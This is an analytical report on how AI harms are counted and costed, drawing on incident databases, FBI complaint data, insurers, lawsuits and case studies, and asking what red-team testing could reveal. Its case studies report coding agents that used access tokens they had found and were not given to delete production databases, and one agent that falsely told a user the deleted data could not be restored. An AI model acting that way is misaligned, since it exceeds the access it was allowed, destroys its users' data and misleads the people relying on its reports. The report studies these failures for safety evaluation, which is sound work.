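| Political fakes and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 | 16% |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 10 | 19 | 11% |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and misuse of a person's likeness | 12 | 12 | 9% |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 | 9% |
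| Agents' mistakes, hacking and other misuse of software | 12 | 11 | 9% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dependence | 9 | 11 | 8% |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 | 6% |
| Gambling, employment and pricing | 3 | 5 | 3% |

Offensive text has no separate heading. The entry most similar to the invented slur is about a Tencent chatbot that reportedly insulted a user who asked for help with coding.

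Fraud is the largest group in both batches, but its share of the same database varies: 15 per cent in Rao and colleagues' study, 38 per cent in Cybernews's count for 2025, and 19 per cent here. The shares differ partly because analysts sort the entries differently. For instance, Atherton puts each entry under one heading, while Cybernews's groups overlap. The finding that fraud is a common type of incident is much more reliable than any of these percentages.

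### How three databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles, which editors review and group into incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The interests of a few people can therefore change the totals. In 2026, reports of AI-generated videos about an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search older local coverage for similar cases. As a result, Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 political entries added from May to July. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

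The OECD runs a more automated monitor. It uses language models to classify groups of articles from Event Registry, a news-data service, as describing an incident, a hazard or neither. By November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,027 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database had reached number 1828. Harm that the smaller database missed probably doesn't account for most of the difference. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about an old event can become a new entry.

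Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Entries in the monitor can also rest on weak evidence. In one, the OECD's AI-written explanation classifies an anonymous claim about layoffs as an incident but describes the claim as unverified.

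The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies only entries from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps, and agreement between the two about fraud is not independent confirmation.

Combined databases still depend on the press. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC collection, and represented each entry by one media article.

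### Which incidents go missing

Before an incident enters a database, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and tell others. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and judge it relevant. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as six filters whose effects multiply. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, fewer than 2 per cent would reach the database.

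Press interest makes some incidents much more likely than others to pass these filters. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of an incident likely to enter a database, in which an American chatbot's shocking reply spreads on social media. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises people in certain postcodes outside the English-speaking world is much less likely to be recorded. The databases should therefore overstate offensive replies relative to slow or hidden harms, yet offensive replies make up a small part of the recent counts. That small share supports the critics better than the number of frauds does, because the bias works against their conclusion.

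Offensive replies may be rare in the incident counts for other reasons. Editors may not consider an insult alone to be harm, and journalists may have tired of such stories. Developers may also have prevented many offensive replies by testing for them, in which case the low count is a poor reason to stop testing.

Deepfake advertisements showing public figures are easy to find because they are public and the person shown can deny making them. In November 2026, the AI Incident Database included a warning from Slovenia's medical chamber about an altered video of a surgeon promoting a supposed parasite remedy. The warning did not identify anyone who had bought the product. Such entries raise the number of recorded frauds whether or not anyone loses money.

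But the number of entries can also greatly understate the number of victims. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes one entry, number 1236, that covers a network of investment scams active in many countries since about 2020. Another entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam that prosecutors say deceived more than 20,000 people with voice-changing software. Counting each of these entries as one incident gives it the same weight as the surgeon's video. According to Sidhu and colleagues, when to count repeated failures as one incident or as many is an open problem.

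Failures inside companies are probably undercounted. If an agent deletes a company's records, the company can restore what it can, tell its customers there was an outage and never mention AI. The February–April batch includes several deletions, among them a company's production database and 15 years of a family's photographs, but the public learns of such cases only if someone discloses them. Huwyler suspects that bias and drift (a model's gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) are rare in the records for the same reason. Companies may also keep quiet about frauds against them, so this undercounting doesn't necessarily mean that agents' mistakes matter more than fraud.

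New laws will not quickly fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act does not require authorities to publish the serious incidents reported to them, and that California's SB 53 has no public disclosure requirement either. Regulators may therefore eventually know much more about incidents than the public databases show.

### What rising counts mean

A rising incident count can reflect wider use of AI or more press coverage as well as greater danger. The OECD says that media coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

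Mengesha and colleagues' case study of chatbots and self-harm separates some of these effects. Using mainly figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that users in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On those estimates, bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but their share of the conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database, meanwhile, rose sixfold.

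These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, which may be badly wrong for companion apps popular with teenagers. For deepfake scams, the researchers did not find good enough data to classify the trend. The growing number of scam entries is therefore good evidence that such scams are widespread, but weak evidence that any one person's risk of encountering one has risen.

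### From counts to costs

Even a complete list of incidents would not rank them by loss. The seven categories in Rao and colleagues' comparison describe types of risk. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the tracker uses a separate severity scale because none of these categories is specific to death, financial loss or property damage.

People find that scale hard to apply consistently. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for several types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for automated rating, but the test covered only ten incidents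 and the reviewers' own agreement was a low standard to match.

An invented year of database entries shows how much the ranking can change once costs enter it:

| Failure | Entries | Average loss | Total recorded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake scam | 120 | $20,000 | $2.4 million |
| False legal citation | 40 | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Agent deletes company data | 8 | $500,000 | $4 million |

Scams make up 71 per cent of the entries. Deletions make up only 5 per cent but account for 61 per cent of the recorded loss. False citations are the second most common entry but account for the smallest share of the loss.

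Unrecorded cases can reverse the order again. If the database records one scam in 100 and one deletion in ten, and the missing cases cost as much on average as the recorded ones, then scams cost $240 million and deletions $40 million. If companies kept so many deletions secret that only one in 1,000 became public, then deletions cost $4 billion and rank first again. The database entries would be the same in either case, so an analyst would need outside evidence to determine which estimate is right.

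## Money lost, according to crime reports, insurers and courts

Most entries in the incident databases don't include the amount of money lost, so ranking AI failures by cost requires other records. Police, insurers and courts do record amounts, but police hear only about crimes, insurers about losses that a policy might cover, and courts about disputes that somebody could afford to bring. A loss that a company absorbs without telling anyone may appear in none of these records.

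### Complaints to the FBI

The most detailed loss figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime for the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for the year. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2 per cent) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3 per cent) of the losses.

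| Crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Reported loss | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
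| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | 5.2% |

Investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the AI losses. The FBI describes criminals who use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations with possible victims. It also describes "investment clubs" that advertise with fake videos of celebrities or chief executives. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. AI can write the email or imitate the manager's voice. The impersonation of a finance director described earlier would probably count as business email compromise.

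The average loss in complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 19 per cent of the complaints that mention AI but only 7 per cent of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss is about $145,000 when the complaint mentions AI and $117,000 when it doesn't. For all other crimes, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,000 respectively.

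People aged 60 or over filed 14 per cent of the AI complaints and reported 39 per cent of the losses, or $352 million. The 214 AI complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of children involved total losses of $9,866, so a ranking by dollars lost would put them near the bottom.

The crime types in the FBI's full list for AI add up to $799 million in losses and 13,496 complaints, which leaves $95 million and 8,868 complaints without a type. The tables for all internet crime also add up to less than their totals, so the gap probably has little to do with AI, but the report contains no explanation.

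### Errors in both directions

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to AI. This loose test can make the total too high. A complaint about a fake fund that promised an "AI trading robot" could meet it even if the robot did not exist and the criminals wrote every message themselves. Victims may also wrongly guess that a voice was cloned. The FBI also counts the whole loss, even if the criminals used AI to write only one email in a six-month deception.

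The total can also be too low, because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a message. The FBI argues that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, and cites the gap between the $632 million in investment losses from complaints that mention AI and the more than $8 billion in all investment losses. This is weak evidence, since the gap would look the same if most of the frauds used no AI, but the FBI's claim is still plausible, at least for written messages. Many victims also never file a complaint, which is why AARP, an organisation for older Americans, thinks the FBI's totals probably represent only a fraction of the true toll.

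Some complaints to the FBI don't include a realistic loss amount. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their combined loss was $0. The FBI's ransomware figures don't normally include lost business, wages, files or equipment, and some victims report no amount. A hospital that refused to pay but closed for a week could add nothing to the total.

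For a developer deciding what to test, the most useful number would be the loss that would not have happened without AI. It is roughly

**extra loss = R × a × u ÷ r**

where *R* is the $893 million, *a* is the share of it that went to criminals who really used AI, *u* is the share of AI-enabled losses that would not have happened without AI, and *r* is the share of all AI-enabled losses that reach the FBI in a complaint mentioning AI. Nobody has measured *a*, *u* or *r*. Suppose that half the recorded losses really involved AI, that AI made the difference in a tenth of such losses, and that half of them reach the FBI. The extra loss is then about $89 million. Suppose instead that *a* is 80 per cent, *u* is 20 per cent and *r* is 10 per cent. The extra loss is then $1.4 billion, sixteen times as much.

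The totals for the smaller categories also depend on a few large cases. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after a deepfake video call in Hong Kong, almost as much as American complainants reported losing to AI-related business email compromise in all of 2025. A single theft of that size could nearly double the category's total. The figures also can't establish a trend, because the FBI has no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024.

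Despite these faults, the FBI's figures are good evidence that investment fraud causes the largest reported losses of any AI-related crime. The other categories would have to be understated by a factor of about 20 to overtake it. Yet OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives little space to fraud.

### Few confirmed insurance claims

Insurers have a strong reason to find out what caused a loss, because the cause often determines whether they have to pay. So far they have confirmed few losses caused by AI. Allianz's *AI Risk*, a statement issued in July 2026, describes the number of clearly confirmed AI losses as limited. By then, AI had risen from tenth to second place in the Allianz Risk Barometer, the company's yearly ranking of business worries.

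Allianz followed this with a longer report in November. According to the report, AI would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss for commercial insurers based on current claims data (reported in Gibson, 2026, *Reported AI losses understate true risk*). The report divides AI losses into four types. The examples below come partly from *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026).

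| Allianz's type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | An AI system causes the harm through a wrong action, decision or output | The victim of a truck crash alleged that a driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot |
| AI-related loss | AI is an important factor, but the loss arises from a legal, management or third-party problem | Shareholders sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do |
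| AI-accelerated loss | Criminals use AI to carry out or enlarge an attack | A deepfake call persuades an employee to send money |
| AI-dependency loss | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the damage last longer or cost more | A retailer's supply-chain platform went down, and warehouses that had relied on its AI went back to paper and picked the wrong goods |

Most red-teaming concerns direct losses, and some concerns the help that criminals get from AI. Losses from dependence on AI are harder for a red team to foresee, because the AI may work perfectly until it becomes unavailable. The retailer's managers could have found their problem by switching the platform off for a morning and watching one warehouse, but no prompt would have exposed it. Michael Daum, who heads Allianz's centre for AI claims, thinks that dependence on AI added more to such losses than the original outage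 did.

Allianz is following individual AI claims worth millions of euros. Two accounts also give an estimate of about $100 million for what insurers might pay, but they differ on what it includes. Hinton writes that a single case like the truck crash or a shareholder suit could cost the insurance industry that much, while Gibson writes that such cases could bring the industry's total losses to around that sum.

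Low numbers of confirmed claims could mean that AI has cost insured companies little, or that insurers have filed the losses under other categories. Allianz favours the second explanation. It describes a "grey area" in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it, and says that many losses are filed under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives against claims about how they ran a company. Most insurers cannot yet track AI claims separately. Allianz's explanation is plausible, but the number of confirmed claims would be low in either case. An insurer could test the explanation by investigating several hundred randomly chosen ordinary claims for AI involvement.

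Insurers also have a commercial interest in warning about AI risks, because worried companies buy more cover. Allianz's finding that it has few confirmed AI claims runs against that interest and rests on its own records, so it deserves more weight than Daum's warning that those claims are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz has published no estimate of how many more claims there might be.

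### How policy wording changes the claims

Insurance claims depend on what policies cover, and coverage is changing. For the RAND Corporation's September 2026 report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined insurers' filings with US state regulators. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them, and a larger group whose policies don't mention AI.

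Since January 2026, ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted them. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion. It applies even to a company's public statements about AI, so an executive who exaggerated the company's technology would have no cover if shareholders sued. Munich Re insures companies against hallucinations, bias, privacy failures and models that perform worse than promised. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the company and its insurer may argue over wording that predates the technology.

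Policy exclusions for AI could make claims data understate losses. A company that loses $4 million when an AI agent deletes its records can claim successfully only if its policy covers the loss. If exclusions spread while companies use more agents, insured losses could fall as total losses rise. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) argues that insurers are already withdrawing from AI cover, and wants the US government to help build a market for it.

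Insurance claims can also overstate losses. The Geneva Association, a research body funded by the insurance industry, found in a survey that companies that use generative AI heavily, or have already had a serious incident with it, tend to be more interested in AI insurance. A specialist AI insurer's customers may therefore have more losses than the average company, so applying their claim rate to the whole economy would give too high a total.

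Coalition, which insures companies against cyber-attacks, is better placed than most to measure the effect of AI. Its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims data from more than 110,000 policyholders and separates the areas in which AI has caused sudden increases in claims from those in which it hasn't yet. The briefing also covers deepfakes that damage a company's reputation and people who use AI to bring abusive lawsuits in large numbers. Coalition can calculate the number of claims per policyholder as well as the total, which isn't possible with an incident database because it doesn't record how many companies could have been affected.

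Coalition has also warned that AI could raise claims and premiums as email and payment fraud become more frequent (Underhill, 2026, in *Coalition*). Coalition agrees with the FBI that fraud is important, but it sells both insurance and security products, and the claims it has already received are much better evidence than this forecast.

### Deepfakes among incidents, copyright among lawsuits

Romanosky and Robinson also compared the AI harms that people report with the ones they sue over. Of the 713 public incidents they examined involving generative AI, 599 (84 per cent) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits they examined, 150 (60 per cent) concerned intellectual property or improper training by developers. Hinton points out that these lawsuits therefore had little to do with anything a model did after release.

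The 84 per cent is much higher than the shares of fraud and fakery in other counts of the same database. RAND looked only at generative AI and grouped all kinds of false content together. It also cautions that many of the incidents are unconfirmed.

The contrast between incidents and lawsuits probably arises because a lawsuit needs a defendant who can be found and can pay. The people who run deepfake scams are usually anonymous and often abroad, so their victims have nobody to sue. An author whose book turns up in a training set can sue a developer with a known address and billions of dollars. Court records therefore over-represent harms by large companies.

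Deployers hardly appear in either set. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, writes that insurance brokers' clients who merely use AI "barely register in the data yet". However, Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, written with MIT and the insurance-technology company Testudo, which concludes that businesses using other companies' AI tools carry most of the risk. Both could be right, because a business that pays for its own mistake produces neither a claim nor a lawsuit. Deployers' losses may also have been small so far. The existing records don't show which explanation is correct. The answer matters for red-teaming because deployers' mistakes are the source of loss that a test of a whole product is most likely to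 find.

### The largest settlement

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over pirated books it had used in training, the largest single amount in the court records. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. The settlement is about two-thirds larger than the total losses in the FBI's AI complaints for the same year.

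A settlement is the price of ending a lawsuit, so the authors' actual loss could have been larger or smaller. For Anthropic, the payment is a material loss. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports from the company's filing for its stock-market listing that its insurance did not fully cover the settlement. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without an upper limit, so it could end up paying for some losses that begin with another party.

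No red team could have prevented this loss by attacking the finished model. A tester can sometimes get a model to reproduce long passages from a book, which is good evidence that the book was in the training data. But the output looks the same whether the developer bought the book or downloaded a pirated copy. A lawyer with access to the company's download records could have found the problem before training began. The largest AI loss with a publicly known amount is therefore not evidence that red teams should have tested for something else.

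### Counts of lawsuits

Other cases are easier to count than to put a dollar value on. Gallagher Re and its partners found more than 700 generative-AI lawsuits in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9 per cent and copyright claims 11.2 per cent. Their combined share is far below RAND's 60 per cent for intellectual property and training.

The two results are closer than they look, because if the total was 700, patent and copyright claims together came to about 160 suits, compared with RAND's 150. The categories don't match exactly, but the totals seem to differ mainly in how many other lawsuits they count as generative-AI cases. Allianz reports 115 suits by the middle of 2026, counting only those by artists and media companies against AI developers. All three sources therefore report roughly 100 to 160 cases, and that range is more useful than any of the percentages.

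Gallagher Re also reports that lawsuits grew by 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025, including 137 per cent in the last year. If those rates refer to new suits each year, roughly half of the 700 date from 2025. Many of these are probably unfinished, and a filing shows only that somebody alleges a loss. Courts will dismiss some suits, and others will settle on secret terms. The large percentage also reflects the small number of suits in 2021 more than the amount of money at stake now.

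Shareholders have brought a smaller but growing number of cases over "AI washing", in which a company overstates what its AI can do. They typically argue that the false claims led them to overpay for shares, which lost value when the truth came out. Cornerstone Research, a litigation consultancy, counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023 and 16 in 2025, according to Hinton. The D&O Diary, a specialist blog, counted 22 in the first eight months of 2026. The blog may define such cases differently from Cornerstone, so the two counts together are weak evidence of how fast the number of cases is growing.

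AI washing is an unusual case for testing because the product need not malfunction or harm its users. Suppose a company tells investors that its software handles 90 per cent of customer requests without staff. If an ordinary evaluation showed that the real figure was 30 per cent, an honest executive would correct the claim, but one who already knew the truth would learn nothing from the test.

### What companies report about themselves

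Surveys could capture losses that companies never report to the police, an insurer or a court, but the executives who answer them often have to guess. In surveys of AI losses such as the one the consultancy EY ran in 2025, one person estimates a whole organisation's losses and decides which to blame on AI. If a salesperson sends a customer a wrong price that a chatbot suggested, one executive might call that an AI loss and another might blame a careless employee. No invoice or court order backs up the answer, and the consultancies that run such surveys often sell advice on managing AI risk.

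Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 297 senior cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2026. Forty-one per cent reported at least one attempt in the past year to deceive staff with a deepfake on an audio call, and 36 per cent reported one on a video call. Hinton (2026), in *Four In Ten CISOs Have Met A Deepfake On A Work Call*, notes that the figures include attempts that staff detected as well as those that succeeded. The survey therefore measures how many organisations faced these attempts, not how much they lost.

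The 41 per cent is about 122 organisations in one modest survey, nearly as many as the 135 complaints about business email compromise involving AI that the FBI received in all of 2025. Most of the attempts may have failed, which would make the survey a poor guide to losses, or companies may seldom report them to the FBI, which would make the FBI's figures too low. In the same survey, 79 per cent of the leaders reported email attacks, so deepfakes have not replaced older methods.

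### Which losses a test could reveal

The table below lists these losses in order of recorded amount. "Testing the model" means sending it requests and examining the replies. "Testing the whole product" means trying the system with its real tools, data, permissions and staff. The judgements about testing are interpretations based on how each kind of loss happens, since none of the sources rated losses this way.

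| Type of loss | Amount on record | Who bears it | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright claims over training data | $1.5 billion, one settlement | Authors at first, then the developer and partly its insurers | No red team; an audit of where the data came from |
| Investment fraud that mentions AI | $632 million in US complaints, 2025 | Individuals, many of them over 60 | Testing the model, in part |
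| Other crimes that mention AI | $261 million in US complaints, 2025 | Individuals and businesses | Testing the model, in part; for payment fraud, a mock attack on the victim's own procedures |
| Exaggerated claims about AI | About $100 million, an estimate for a large case | Shareholders, then companies and their insurers | Testing the whole product, if somebody compares the results with the claims |
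| Accidents involving AI safety systems in vehicles | About $100 million, an estimate for a large case | Injured people, then manufacturers and insurers | Testing the whole product |
| Sexual exploitation of children, in complaints that mention AI | $9,866 in US complaints, 2025 | Children and their families | Testing the model, where criminals used it to make images or messages |
| Wrong advice, deleted data and other mistakes by AI in use | No total | Deployers and their customers | Testing the whole product, and sometimes the model alone |
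| Reliance on AI during an outage | No total | Deployers and their customers | Testing the whole product, by switching it off |

AI's contribution to fraud losses is very uncertain. A red team can test whether a model will write a romance scammer's messages or clone a stranger's voice, but it can't easily find out whether a refusal would save anyone's money, because the criminal may use a different model or write the messages by hand. This is the unknown *u* in the formula above. If criminals needed AI for only a tenth of the $632 million in investment fraud, even perfect refusals by every model would have prevented about $63 million. The victim's bank or employer may have better ways to stop the theft. For example, an employer could stage a fake call from its finance director and see whether staff release a payment without calling back to check.

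These records therefore only partly support the critics' complaint. Fraud costs far more than its place in published testing would suggest, and testers could examine it more closely. But there is no total for losses from AI agents' mistakes, which critics most often want red teams to look for, so the public evidence does not show whether those mistakes cost more than fraud or much less.

The amounts in the table overlap, so adding them up would count some losses more than once. The complaints about the exploitation of children also have ordinary crime types, such as extortion, so the FBI's other AI figures already include the $9,866. The FBI's $11.4 billion total for cryptocurrency includes $659 million of the AI losses. Allianz's November report cites the $893 million in its discussion of AI-accelerated losses, so adding Allianz's figures to the FBI's would count it twice. RAND and Gallagher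 Re probably counted many of the same lawsuits. Adding insurers' payments to reported losses would also count money twice. If thieves steal $25 million and an insurer repays $10 million of it, the loss is still $25 million, but a total that included both the complaint and the claim would be $35 million.

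## Costly incidents and whether earlier tests covered them

No public record totals the cost of AI agents' mistakes, so the best remaining evidence comes from individual cases. This section describes six: coding agents that deleted databases, the Arup fraud, the Binance theft, invented legal citations, the lawsuits over ChatGPT, and agents that left their test environments. The questions for each are who lost what, whether anyone had published a test for that failure beforehand, and whether the fault lay in the model, its permissions, or the people around it.

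### Coding agents that deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a popular coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a mismatched login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It used an access token, which works like a password, that it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

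The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On the Sunday, Railway recovered the missing data from separate disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Nobody has published a figure for the loss, which consisted of more than 30 hours of disruption and a lot of emergency work, mostly at small businesses that had never chosen to use an AI agent.

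Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 for destructive actions before releasing it in February. The model's system card describes more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved wiping data volumes. Another Claude model graded the results from 1 to 10. Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor and more likely to warn users when their instructions would destroy data.

The same card reports less reassuring behaviour when Anthropic's own staff used the model. When it needed to log in to GitHub, a site for storing code, the model found another user's misplaced token and used it instead of asking. Another time, it destroyed a user's existing changes. Anthropic concluded that the issues its newer tests had revealed did not pose "major novel safety risks". The card had thus described behaviour like both parts of the PocketOS accident, the borrowed token and the destructive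 command, more than two months before the accident.

The scenario tests were less like the accident than they look. In several of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for something dangerous, but nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. The new model did better than the previous one, but that doesn't show how often it will delete data in ordinary use. Anthropic found that extra instructions made the model noticeably safer, and it changed Claude Code, its own coding tool, to restrain the model's initiative. But PocketOS was using Cursor, and Crane says his project already had explicit safety rules.

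Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. He argues that Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular tasks. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but customers could easily miss them. Both are partly right. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit access to one workspace, project or environment, and a token for the staging environment alone might well have prevented the accident. But they don't separate managing web addresses from deleting data.

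Railway had also made deletion much riskier for software than for people, because customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but no such period if a program sent the command directly. Railway had documented this design, and an employee explained it in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer, who had lost data on 13 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

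Cooper's first reply to Crane was "We have evals for this." He didn't specify which evals, but Abdelwahab describes continuous tests of Railway's own AI agent, which asks users to review destructive changes first. Cursor's agent acted directly on Railway's systems, so Railway's agent could have passed every test without protecting PocketOS. Railway's protection may also have been incomplete. In the Railway forum thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo alleges that an integrated agent deleted a database while investigating a connection error, and the thread contains no public reply from Railway. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic to comment on the PocketOS deletion, but Leib's article includes no answer from either.

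Replit, which lets people build apps by giving instructions to an AI agent, had a similar accident in July 2025. Its agent deleted a live database of business contacts belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he then recovered it by hand. According to a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered it. The data was recovered in both accounts, but the heading of the event's entry on the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page refers to "Loss of Production Data".

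SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company then separated development databases from live ones, which would protect live data even if the agent ignored its instructions again. Nobody appears to have published a test of Replit's agent for this failure before the accident, but general tests existed. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues gave agents simulated tools and tasks in which a mistake could be expensive. Even the safest agent failed about 24 per cent of the time.

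Both accidents closely resemble the invented $4 million deletion, but they probably cost far less because somebody could recover the data. The amount of data permanently lost depended on what the agents' permissions let them destroy and how much of it was backed up.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the engineering firm's finance director in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what looked like the director and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said everybody else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about £20 million. Arup said that the fraud had not affected its financial stability and that nobody had broken into its internal systems.

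Companies had reason to expect this kind of fraud. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice to steal €220,000 from a British energy firm. Published tests mostly measured whether software could recognise a fake. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, the best program was right about 65 per cent of the time on videos unlike those it had trained on. That was a good reason not to rely on detection, but the challenge didn't test whether a finance employee would release the money.

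The software that made the video had no access to Arup's bank accounts and probably worked as intended. The criminals exploited a payment procedure that accepted a video call as proof of identity. A staged phone call could have tested that procedure without any AI. A test of the video software might have shown that it would copy a stranger's face, but not that criminals could use the copy to steal £20 million.

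### The Binance theft

Around 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That is about seven times the $893 million in losses from AI-related crime reported to the FBI for all of 2025. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that Binance and its partners froze roughly $3 billion of the assets, though these may not be recovered. Binance also suspended withdrawals, so customers temporarily lost access to their money. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance said it had replenished 98 per cent of the affected token assets by 31 October. The exchange therefore seems to be bearing most of the loss.

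The FBI blames North Korea for the Binance theft (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Binance disclosed that the thieves had used one of its internal AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026; The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026).

The full $6.3 billion should not be counted as a loss caused by AI. Ori Segal, a security executive, told the Jerusalem Post that the exchange's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. An earlier theft supports this view. In February 2025, hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The FBI identified them as the same North Korean group, and the Associated Press account of that attack does not mention AI. The tool may have made the Binance theft easier, faster or larger, but nobody has published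 an estimate of how much.

No published test of the tool appears to exist, and companies rarely publish system cards for software that only their staff use. The developer of the underlying model could not have tested it with Binance's data and permissions, but Binance could have, and it was responsible for deciding what the tool could access. Like the impersonation fraud, the theft would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, whatever its size, because people directed it.

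### Invented legal citations

Courts have imposed many small penalties for invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a lawyer in New York submitted a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them. Some later penalties have been larger. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025), a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 for false citations from AI tools. These sums don't account for most of the time that opposing lawyers and judges spend looking for decisions that don't exist.

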